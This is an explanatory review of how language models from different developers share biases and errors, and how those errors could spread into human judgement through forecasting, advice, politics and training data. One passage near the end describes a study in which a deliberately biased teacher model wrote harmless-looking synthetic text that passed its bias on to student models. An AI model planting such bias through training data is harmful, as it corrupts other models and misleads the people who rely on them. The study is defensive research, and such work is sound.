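# Shared biases in language models and how they could spread into collective human judgement

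## Why independent errors matter and how models could make them shared

Large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. People use them to look up facts, weigh evidence and estimate how likely something is. Models from different developers have a shared bias when they err in the same direction on the same questions. If many people rely on such models, the bias could spread to their own judgements, and then to those of the groups they belong to, such as forecasting platforms, markets, committees and electorates.

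Groups are exposed to this because much of what makes their judgement good comes from their members being wrong in different ways. Psychologists and statisticians call the effect the wisdom of crowds, and the standard example is an ox. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published the guesses from a competition at an English livestock show, where visitors had paid sixpence to guess what the animal would weigh after slaughter. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and corrected several slips in the published figures. The 787 usable guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so plenty of visitors missed badly. Their mean was 1,197 pounds. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds. (Galton himself preferred the median, which was 11 pounds too high.)

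### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose each person's estimate is the truth plus two errors: a common bias, b, which is the same for everyone, and noise, which differs from person to person, averages zero and has standard deviation σ. When the estimates are averaged, a guess 40 pounds too high cancels one 40 pounds too low. But if every visitor had first weighed the ox on the same faulty scale, which read 40 pounds heavy, that error would have stayed in the average no matter how many visitors guessed.

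Noise can also be partly shared. Let ρ be the correlation between two people's noise: 0 if they err independently, 1 if they err in lockstep. The variance of an average of N estimates then contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) cross terms of ρσ², all divided by N². Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the group's average:

b² + σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N

When ρ = 0, the second term is σ²/N, so the typical error from noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. When ρ is positive, the second term cannot fall below ρσ², however many people join. Averaging does not reduce b² in either case.

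The effective number of forecasters comes from asking how many independent people would have the same noise in their average. Setting σ² divided by that number equal to the second term gives

N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

which approaches 1/ρ as the group grows. The idea is old. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and found the upper limits "remarkably low". Take 100 people with σ = 20 and no common bias. If they err independently, their average is typically off by 2. If ρ = 0.3, it is off by about 11, and a million people would do no better.

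| Correlation ρ | Effective number among 100 people | Typical error of their average (σ = 20) | Ceiling on the effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 | none |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 17.9 | 1.25 |

Real crowds already make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of whether model errors have reached a forecasting community, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for the correlation between human forecasters' errors. At those levels, even a very large crowd is equivalent to only about three to ten independent people. The concern is that language models could push this effective number further down, towards one.

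Combined disease forecasts have lost accuracy to shared errors for years. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), the combined COVID-19 forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention beat a simple baseline by 34%, while unbiased models with uncorrelated errors would have beaten it by 97%. The 97% figure looks too high. By the square-root rule, 28 models that are each 13% better than the baseline would together be about 84% better, which is still far more than 34%.

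The correlation ρ is measured across many questions. On a single question, an error that everyone shares is a bias. It shows up as correlation only when the group runs too high together on some questions and too low together on others. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, therefore split error into an overall bias, an error common to all answers on one question, and a random remainder. Averaging the answers removes only the random remainder. A group's average answer can therefore be badly wrong on each of a hundred questions even if its overall bias across them is zero (b = 0).

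A single ρ also hides how often all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that every model in its pool failed on 3.0% of a set of hard questions, although the average correlation between pairs implied only 0.5%. Part of that gap comes from a crude measure of correlation, but these rare joint failures can still be several times more common than an effective number calculated from averages suggests.

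Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a crowd can lose to shared errors. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) calls a crowd wise if its combined judgement has a smaller expected squared error than a member picked at random. Most crowds meet this definition, even biased ones, because a random member's expected squared error is b² + σ² and the group's cannot exceed it. Correlated errors take away the crowd's advantage over its typical member without making it worse than that member. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) found that real crowds have only a moderate advantage, and attributed their fame to selective attention to the successes. If this is right, shared errors would take away a smaller advantage than the story of the ox implies.

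### Measuring errors in forecasts

Much of the evidence on models concerns yes-or-no events, which need their own measures. The signed error of a forecast is the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, the signed error is −0.3 if it happens and +0.7 if it does not. The Brier score is the average of the squared errors, so lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score does not show the direction of the errors, and two models with equal scores may fail on quite different questions. The relevant measure for shared bias is the error correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two forecasters' signed errors rise and fall together across questions.

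A weakness of this measure is that some of the correlation between any two forecasters' errors comes from the unpredictability of the events rather than a shared defect. For example, if two forecasters correctly give 70% to each of a hundred events, and 70 of them happen, their signed errors are identical on every event. Their error correlation is 1, though neither has made a mistake that better judgement could have avoided.

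### When people see each other's answers

Before language models, when a crowd judged badly, the usual suspected cause was its members' influence on one another. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student sat in a closed cubicle and answered every question five times. Between rounds, depending on the condition, students saw no information about the others' answers, the group's average, or everyone's estimates so far. The experimenters paid students for answers close to the truth, not for agreeing with others.

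Seeing other people's estimates sharply reduced the diversity of the group's answers but did not significantly reduce its collective error. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers. Lorenz and colleagues scored each group from 0 to 6 by how centrally the truth lay among its estimates, and seeing others' estimates lowered that score by about one point. Participants nevertheless became more confident.

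The study's title overstates this result. The groups' average estimates did not get worse, and they improved slightly when students saw the group's average. Individual estimates did not get worse on average either. The diversity prediction theorem states that a group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. If the group's error stays the same while the variance falls, the members' average squared error must fall too. Farrell made this objection in the same journal, and Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted the arithmetic. They were worried about outsiders who consult the group. A minister who hears twelve confident experts assumes that the truth lies somewhere among their answers, but it may lie outside that range if the experts have influenced each other enough.

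Later work found that the effect of social influence depends on the group's initial estimates. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When initial estimates had a long tail of large overestimates, groups did better if a few people had most of the influence, because the tail would otherwise pull the average away from the true value. When initial estimates were closer to a bell curve, concentrated influence made groups do worse. An argument about language models therefore cannot assume that influence always makes groups less accurate.

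### One source, consulted in private

A second line of research studies algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. The familiar worry comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out the crops in a region that has planted a single variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

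In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. For several standard models of ranking errors, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, but the two firms together hire worse people than if both had kept their own evaluators. The loss falls on the firm that hires second, because it takes the next name on the shared list, with any mistakes still in it, while its own evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates independently.

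The losses in their examples are small: about 4% in one case with three candidates, and a fall from 0.552 to 0.551 per firm in a case with three firms. Under one common ranking model there is no loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the damage in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there is not grave. The mechanism is also specific to competition for the same candidates, and the model involves no averaging. The incentive does carry over to collective judgement. Each user can be right to adopt the better tool even when this leaves the group worse off, and people may not notice the loss because it need not cause a dramatic failure.

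Spiro extends the idea to what people believe. In an epistemic monoculture, many people's judgements depend on sources that fail in the same way. A language model that millions of people consult in private differs from both the Zurich experiment and the hiring market, mostly in ways that make the problem worse.

In Zurich the information came from the group itself, so the students converged near their own centre. A model's answer comes from outside the group and can move that centre. Suppose that 100 people with independent errors of typical size 20 each move 40% of the way towards an answer that is 10 too high. Each person's typical error drops from 20 to under 13, but the model has added to b on that question. The group's average is now about 4 too high, and recruiting more people who do the same will not correct it.

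Two colleagues who each asked a model at home and then agree in a meeting appear to have reached their views independently, because nobody saw them consult it. Traditional protections, such as secret ballots and separate interviews, keep members of a group from influencing one another but do nothing about a source that reached them all beforehand. The reach of models also means that people who never meet can come to share an error. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review of research on language and reasoning, points out that millions of users receive the same suggestions from the same few systems.

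Models generate text partly at random, but this randomness does very little to make their errors differ between conversations. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested its effect by collecting 2.5 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized open models to questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. For the typical model, about 91% of the variance in error was common to all its answers on a question. Averaging thirty answers cut the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas it would have fallen by at least 74% if the answers had been unbiased on each question. The study did not test the most capable models, and the answers it averaged together all came from the same prompt. Real users bring their own wording and circumstances, which may make the errors more varied.

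### What would have to be true

Spiro sets out three conditions that are all necessary for an epistemic monoculture of this kind to do harm:

1. Models are biased, in the sense that their errors have a systematic direction.
2. The biases are correlated across models, so that switching to another provider does not restore diversity.
3. People absorb the biases into their own judgements.

These are enough for a change in what people believe. For harm, the argument needs two more:

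4. The error matters to a decision. Moving the chance of rain from 30% to 35% alters few plans, while the same five points can decide a loan application that sits near a bank's cut-off.
5. Independent correction is too weak to remove the error. Tomorrow's weather corrects today's forecast for free. A forecast about 2045 gets no such help, and depends on people who reached their view another way and whose view still counts.

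All five are matters of degree, and the first three multiply together. In the example above, if only half of the 100 people had consulted the model, the average would have moved by 2 instead of 4. If few people consult a model, or its users mostly ignore its answers, a large shared bias may have less effect than a small one that everybody copies.

The third condition is the hardest to observe, because people and models can also come to agree by responding to the same evidence. Suppose a forecasting community gives an event a 40% chance in October, a model gives it 70%, and by February the community's estimate has risen to 55%. If the event then happens, the most likely explanation is that people updated on news. Propagation here means that using models shifts human judgements towards the models' errors. It excludes shifts caused by shared evidence and shifts towards the truth.

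Spiro separates the two by comparing the community's shift on each question with the distance from its earlier forecast to the actual outcome and the distance from that forecast to the model's answer. Only movement that tracks the model's answer, after allowing for movement towards the outcome, is a candidate for propagation. Such movement could still have another cause, since one misleading news report can push people and models to the same wrong number even if nobody consulted a model. Ruling that out requires comparing people who used a model with similar people who did not, preferably with access assigned at random.

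## How strongly the errors of different models are correlated

Researchers can check the first two conditions, that models err in a systematic direction and that models from different developers err together. They can do this without observing users, by asking several models questions with known answers.

### Three models on 568 forecasting questions

Spiro used 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the chances of future events into a community forecast. The questions resolved between January 2019 and December 2025, and each had at least 20 human forecasters. Spiro gave the title and background of every question to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked each model for a single probability with no explanation.

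| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Metaculus crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all 568 questions | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, 414 questions without suspected leaks | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |
| Average signed error | +0.118 | +0.071 | +0.140 | not given |

All three models did much worse than the crowd, and all three leaned towards "yes" by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Luck does not explain a lean of that size, because over 568 questions, chance in the outcomes would typically shift the average signed error by only about one point.

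The models also missed the same questions. The error correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, for an average of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three amount to "a single oracle with noise", equivalent to about 1.3 independent models. But the effective number of forecasters for three models with this correlation is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.18. The paper's 1.3 is 1/0.77, the limit that the effective number approaches as more such models are added. On these figures, consulting a second and third model adds the equivalent of less than a fifth of an independent forecaster.

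GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out in 2024, and their developers have replaced them several times since. They had no access to news and no chance to reason before answering. Newer systems forecast considerably better.

Spiro ran the models in 2025 on questions that had resolved as early as 2019, so the models' training text may have contained some of the answers. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were correct with more than 95% confidence. Removing these 154 questions (27%) raised the average error correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78. The filter is crude, because it discards easy questions that the models could answer without a leak and keeps questions whose answers were in the training text of only one or two models. On the remaining 414 questions, GPT-4o and Gemini scored hardly better than a forecaster who always says 50%, which probably understates their accuracy.

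### How much of the correlation comes from the events

The figure of 0.77 overstates shared bias, because the models are all scored against the same chance outcomes. Let p* be the best probability anyone could have given with the information available at the time. A model's signed error is the sum of its own deviation (its forecast minus p*) and outcome noise (p* minus the outcome), which is the same for every forecaster of the same question.

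Call the variance of the outcome noise V, the variance of each model's own deviations D, and the covariance between two models' deviations C. If the deviations are unrelated to the outcome noise, the error correlation between the two models is

r = (V + C)/(V + D)

Suppose the two models have no shared error, so that C = 0, and that V = 0.10 and D = 0.03. The formula gives 0.10/0.13, or 0.77. Two unbiased forecasters with independent errors could therefore have produced Spiro's headline result.

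The Metaculus crowd's Brier score can be used to estimate how much of the correlation is real. That score equals the average outcome noise, V, plus the crowd's average squared deviation from p*, so V cannot be larger than 0.084. The following calculation uses Spiro's published figures but does not appear in the paper. Subtracting each model's squared average error from its Brier score gives an average error variance of 0.1625, and multiplying that by the correlation of 0.77 gives an average covariance of about 0.125. Subtracting 0.084 from both leaves a variance of 0.079 and a covariance of 0.041, so the models' own deviations have a correlation of about 0.53. The correlations for the three pairs are 0.63, 0.49 and 0.45. On the 414 filtered questions, the same method gives nearly 0.6 if the discarded questions contributed errors close to zero.

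Because 0.084 is an upper limit on the noise, 0.53 is a lower limit on the correlation, provided that the assumptions hold. The result is sensitive to them:

| Assumed outcome noise V | Correlation between the models' own deviations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 0.084 | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.125 | about 0 |

The most doubtful assumption is that the crowd had no more information than the models. Spiro does not state how long after a question opened the crowd made the forecast that was scored. If it was made late, the crowd had news that the models lacked, and events were harder to predict with the models' information than 0.084 implies. In Metaculus's own track record, the crowd scored 0.107 to 0.126 on past questions. With noise of 0.107, the remaining correlation would be about 0.33, and with noise of 0.126, no correlation would remain. The calculation also assumes that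 the models' deviations were unrelated to the outcomes, and leaked answers would violate that assumption.

A correlation of roughly 0.5 or more is a fair estimate if people and models had the same information, but it could be much lower if they did not. This figure does not include the models' shared lean towards "yes", because a correlation ignores any error that is constant across questions.

Outcome noise also undermines Spiro's comparison with people, whose errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If V is 0.084, two independent forecasters as accurate as these models would still have an error correlation of about 0.52. The human range therefore probably comes from a different kind of question, so the "3–5 times higher" figure does not compare people and models on equal terms. A fair comparison would score individual people and models on the same events.

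### Questions with settled answers

Exam questions have no outcome noise, because the answer is fixed before anyone responds. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used such questions to compare several hundred models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took answers from two public leaderboards that draw on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

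On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. On a leaderboard hosted by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance would predict.

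When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by about two percentage points on HELM and seven on Hugging Face. Accuracy made a larger difference on HELM. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed. The highest agreement between models from unrelated companies was 99.87%, for a Google model and one from the firm Writer. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Comparing their answers would have caught almost none of the errors on questions they both missed.

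These percentages do not translate directly into an error correlation, and random guessing is a weak baseline. Exam writers choose wrong options that match common mistakes, so students who miss a question also tend to pick the same wrong option. Answer keys contain mistakes too, so two strong models marked wrong for the same answer are sometimes both right. Such cases must account for a growing share of the models' joint errors as accuracy rises.

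Kim and colleagues also examined how these shared errors affect people who rely on several models. When one model graded another, a common practice, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, while independent rankings would have left out 0.3% (0.75 to the twentieth power). Part of that gap is legitimate, since firms that all judge well will turn down the same weak candidates.

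### Which newer models still differ

If better models agree more in their mistakes, newer models' forecasts should be even closer together. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that this is true of some newer models but not others. They work at Mantic, a forecasting company, and wanted to know which models are worth combining. They tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems, all resolved between May and July 2025. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a version of OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions. Each model made three forecasts per question after a search step had gathered evidence.

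GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave probabilities close to Gemini's. Those from Grok 4 and the specially trained model differed more, although all five models scored within a few points of one another. Aitchison and colleagues then scored all 101 possible mixtures of five forecasts per question, with at most three from any one model. The best mixture had two forecasts from the specially trained model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi.

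Each model's contribution was measured by removing it and finding the best mixture of the remaining models. Mixtures were scored on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points, even though Grok was only third best on its own. Removing the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two are nearly interchangeable.

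The Chinese model's forecasts clustered with those of two American models, while a third American model's stood apart, so switching providers is not a reliable way to get a different opinion. The gains from combining models are small and uncertain. Aitchison and colleagues gave no confidence intervals, and they picked the best mixture on the same 113 questions that they used to score it, which favours combinations that did well by luck. They also measured the distance between forecasts, not between errors, so some of the closeness may be shared accuracy. The models all worked from evidence that a single procedure had collected, whereas two people who ask two chatbots may well get answers based on different searches.

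### Answers with no single correct version

Much of what people ask a model has many acceptable answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that models from different developers give similar responses to these requests too. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses fell into two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. To measure similarity more generally, they converted responses into lists of numbers that represent meaning and compared them on a scale where 1 means identical. Even with a setting intended to make responses more varied, 61% of pairs of responses to the same prompt scored above 0.8.

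*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examines this evidence and finds that the baseline was too low. Jiang and colleagues had compared their pairs with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11, and any two texts on the same topic would score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them pass the 0.8 mark. The original rate of passing 0.8 is still two to three times higher, so a real effect remains, but it is much smaller.

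Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the two clusters did not hold up when they sorted responses by what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses from 15 newer models. In the 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. One dominant metaphor is no better than two for a user who tries another provider in the hope of getting a different idea.

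Time, however, was one of the least varied of twelve topics. Across all twelve, prompts that asked for something startling or different cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable responses, so users can reduce some of the sameness by asking. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study had human answers to compare, so nobody knows whether the models' answers are less varied than people's on this task.

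The same tendency shows up in answers about facts. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a small standard selection. In the largest measurement, *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025 about 155 topics, using 200 different prompts for each topic. They split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. Their score is the number of equally common claims that would give the same spread, much as the effective number of forecasters is the number of independent people equivalent to a correlated crowd.

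GPT-5 had the highest score of any system, 2,621. The top 40 pages from a Google search on the same topics scored 3,110, and the method probably understates the difference. The search results were therefore at least 18.7% more varied than GPT-5's answers. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) incorrectly says that GPT-5 is at least 18.7% less varied than Google, when the correct figure is about 16%.

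Wright and colleagues also found that variety had risen over three years in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen. Letting a model consult search results greatly increased variety. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. On topics tied to particular countries, the answers matched English Wikipedia more closely than the local-language version.

This study measured the range of claims within each system and did not test whether different systems agree. A wider range is also not necessarily more accurate, since forty web pages contain more false claims than one good summary. The study still weakens the idea that models are becoming more alike. Newer models may be offering a wider range of claims while their remaining mistakes grow more similar.

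### Advice and political opinions

The clearest example of a bias that many models share comes from advice, which is closer to a decision than a metaphor or a summary is. In a study published in autumn 2026, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada tested whether chatbots favour existing arrangements. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a news article on their work, describes a political staffer who is considering a rule that would pause wind turbines while birds migrate. The rule would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. If the rule is already in force and the staffer is considering repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

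The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this type and gave them to six chatbots with every cost from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. This produced 28,800 responses. The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. Only 6.2% of the variation in the answers depended on which chatbot was responding. Two models released in 2026 showed the same pattern.

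The design has an advantage over the forecasting studies, because nobody needs to know the right answer. The trade-off is the same in both versions, so a consistent adviser would recommend the pause equally often in each. Some caution about repeal is sensible, since an existing policy may have reasons behind it that the question leaves out. People prefer the status quo too, but models seem to prefer it more strongly. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment in which models endorsed doing nothing in moral dilemmas more often than human participants did.

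Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of this lean. For cars, however, the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended electric models less often than people already buy them in almost every jurisdiction. In Spiro's forecasting results, models gave too much probability to events happening, whereas in advice they resisted new plans. Neither a general habit of saying "yes" nor general caution would explain both, so a shared bias found in one task is weak evidence about bias in another.

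Political lean shows how much results depend on the task. A lean shared by all models could shift a population's views in one direction, even though a view about policy is not an error in the way a failed forecast is. Earlier researchers mostly gave models questionnaires and found them left of centre. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) repeated this with 66 models, using 75 policy questions that candidates for the Swiss parliament answer. The models agreed most with members of parliament on the left, and agreement fell steadily towards the right.

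Barmettler then gave nine leading models 48 real Swiss referendums to vote on, in four languages. Their votes were centrist, without the earlier leftward pattern, and varied with the language of the question. Two of the nine voted "no" on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative, which looks more like the Waterloo result than like partisanship. Developers' models also differ more on politics than in other areas. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reports that six chatbots, including Grok, DeepSeek and Arya, handled political questions very differently, and that some had clearer partisan slants. Switching to another chatbot may therefore bring a different opinion on politics, and a questionnaire result is a poor guide to the advice a voter would get on an actual proposal.

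### Correlated compared with what?

Each of these measurements compares the models with a baseline, an assumption about what independent models would look like. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of baseline can determine the result. Their objection comes from within the field, since Garg also worked on the leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan helped devise the hiring model that started much of this work.

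Two models can agree more often because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model answers half of an exam correctly. If each had an even chance on every question, independently of the other, they would be both right or both wrong on 50% of the questions. But if half the questions are easy, so that each model gets 90% of them right, and half are hard, so that each gets 10% right, two models with no other connection would match on 82% of the questions (0.9² + 0.1²).

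Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a standard method from educational testing, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each possible answer. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess correlation on HELM disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. They also proved that, for any pattern of results, some baseline is flexible enough to make the models look independent. In the extreme case, the baseline includes a separate chance of success for every model on every question. If that chance is set to 1 wherever the model was right and 0 wherever it was wrong, no agreement is left to explain.

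In their next experiment, however, Jo and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's models alone and found almost no excess correlation, even though these models presumably have a good deal in common. The method estimates difficulty from the models themselves, so a question that they all miss counts as hard, and errors shared by every available model are the hardest to detect. As the researchers added models from other developers, some of which answered those questions correctly, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared.

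Jo and colleagues do not decide which of these readings fits the HELM results. On Hugging Face, they found two groups of models that corresponded to developers and model families. Neither overall accuracy nor type of question could explain the groups. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists among the Hugging Face models.

How much this weakens the earlier findings depends on what they are used for. If someone averages the answers of several models and all of them choose the same wrong option, the average is wrong, whether the cause is similar training or a misleading question. Kim and colleagues' finding that models often choose the same wrong answer therefore still stands as a warning to users. Their evidence is weaker for the further claim that models share errors more often than any group of competent answerers would on the same questions.

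Forecasting questions raise the same problem, since a surprising outcome makes a question hard for everybody. Subtracting the crowd's Brier score, as in the calculation above, is one choice of baseline, and the estimated correlation ranged from 0.77 to zero depending on that choice. Spiro's average lean towards "yes" is much more robust, because it comes from comparing forecasts with how often events happened, which requires no assumption about independence. The status quo result is more robust still, because it comes from comparing each chatbot with itself under two wordings.

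To learn whether models share more errors than people do, researchers would need human answers to the same questions, and these are becoming harder to get. In a small pilot, Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to respond to three of the prompts. They suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the responses.

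## Why separately built models acquire the same biases

Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), then to imitate example answers (fine-tuning), and then to give the kind of answer that human or automated raters prefer (preference optimization). Once in use, the model may also search the web before it answers. Competing companies draw on similar material at every stage. Spiro suggests that the forecasts are correlated because the models learn from overlapping text, go through similar preference training, and nearly all use the same basic design, the transformer.

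### Overlapping training text

Most companies keep their training text secret, but researchers can compare the open collections. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compared those in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. The largest overlaps were between collections derived from Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web. Two teams that filtered the archive independently kept the same 9.19 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Turkish. Text from elsewhere overlapped much less, and a collection of academic PDFs shared almost no text with the other Arabic sources.

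Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two kinds of error. Some errors depend on chance during training, and a second model trained on the same text may well avoid them. Others come from gaps in the text, and retraining on it does not remove them. Suppose that one example in a thousand concerns a rare disease, and that five developers train on the same random sample of 1,000 examples. About 37% of the time, the sample will contain nothing about the disease, and all five models will fail on it. If each developer had drawn a separate sample, all five would have missed the disease only 0.7% of the time. A single shared sample of 5,000 examples would do just as well, so the improvement comes from the extra data. The web is not a random sample, however, and a larger crawl cannot add information that nobody has put online.

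If such gaps caused most shared errors, models would tend to fail together on whole groups of questions that need the same facts. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for these groups in the answers of 24 models and found little beyond differences in overall skill. The strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one very small model.

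The best evidence that biases enter during pretraining comes from an experiment that swapped fine-tuning data between models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of example answers their developers had used to fine-tune them. They fine-tuned each model three times on each set and scored the resulting versions on 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Versions with the same pretraining had more similar biases than versions with the same fine-tuning data. On a measure of clustering that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

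Even 0.10 is low, so neither factor explains most of the variation. Overlapping training text makes shared biases likely but doesn't guarantee them. Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo and T5 because some of their biases ran in opposite directions, although both models had learned largely from web text.

In tests reported in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four model families made the same errors about the world's writing systems, attributing some features to them too often and others too rarely. The paper argues that web text is the cause because it is the only thing the families have in common. But they also share a basic design and similar preference training, so this argument does not show that web text is the cause.

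### Training data written by other models

Developers also train models on text that other models have written. In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the answers of a "teacher". *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) explains that the teacher smooths out random mistakes in the original data, so a student can end up better than if it had learned from that data directly. If the teacher is systematically wrong, however, the student learns the error too. Distillation therefore leaves systematic errors, which do not cancel out between models as random ones might.

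The same paper notes that distillation was an important part of training the Chinese model DeepSeek, and that OpenAI alleges ChatGPT was the teacher. If the allegation is true, a user who switches from ChatGPT to DeepSeek may encounter some of the same errors.

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) tested this route by having a deliberately biased teacher model write training text that looked harmless. Models from three families (Llama, Mistral and OLMo) all became more biased after fine-tuning on it. Creative writing had the largest effect, but even code passed on some of the bias. This was a simulated attack, so it shows that bias can spread between families this way, but not how often it does. Student models also don't always copy their teacher faithfully. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that distillation can make a student rely more on misleading cues, and that the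 effect varies by type of bias.

Shared fine-tuning data can also pass on unintended quirks. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined three sizes of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The three were trained on the same example answers, and all of them, including the largest, picked up the same quirks, such as unusually short replies in Malay and Indonesian.

Training two models on the same model-written data does not make their biases the same, though. One of the fine-tuning sets in Itzhak and colleagues' second comparison was ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Llama 2 and Mistral kept distinct patterns of bias after training on it.

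### Preference optimization

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard mathematics of preference optimization. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly scores count, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

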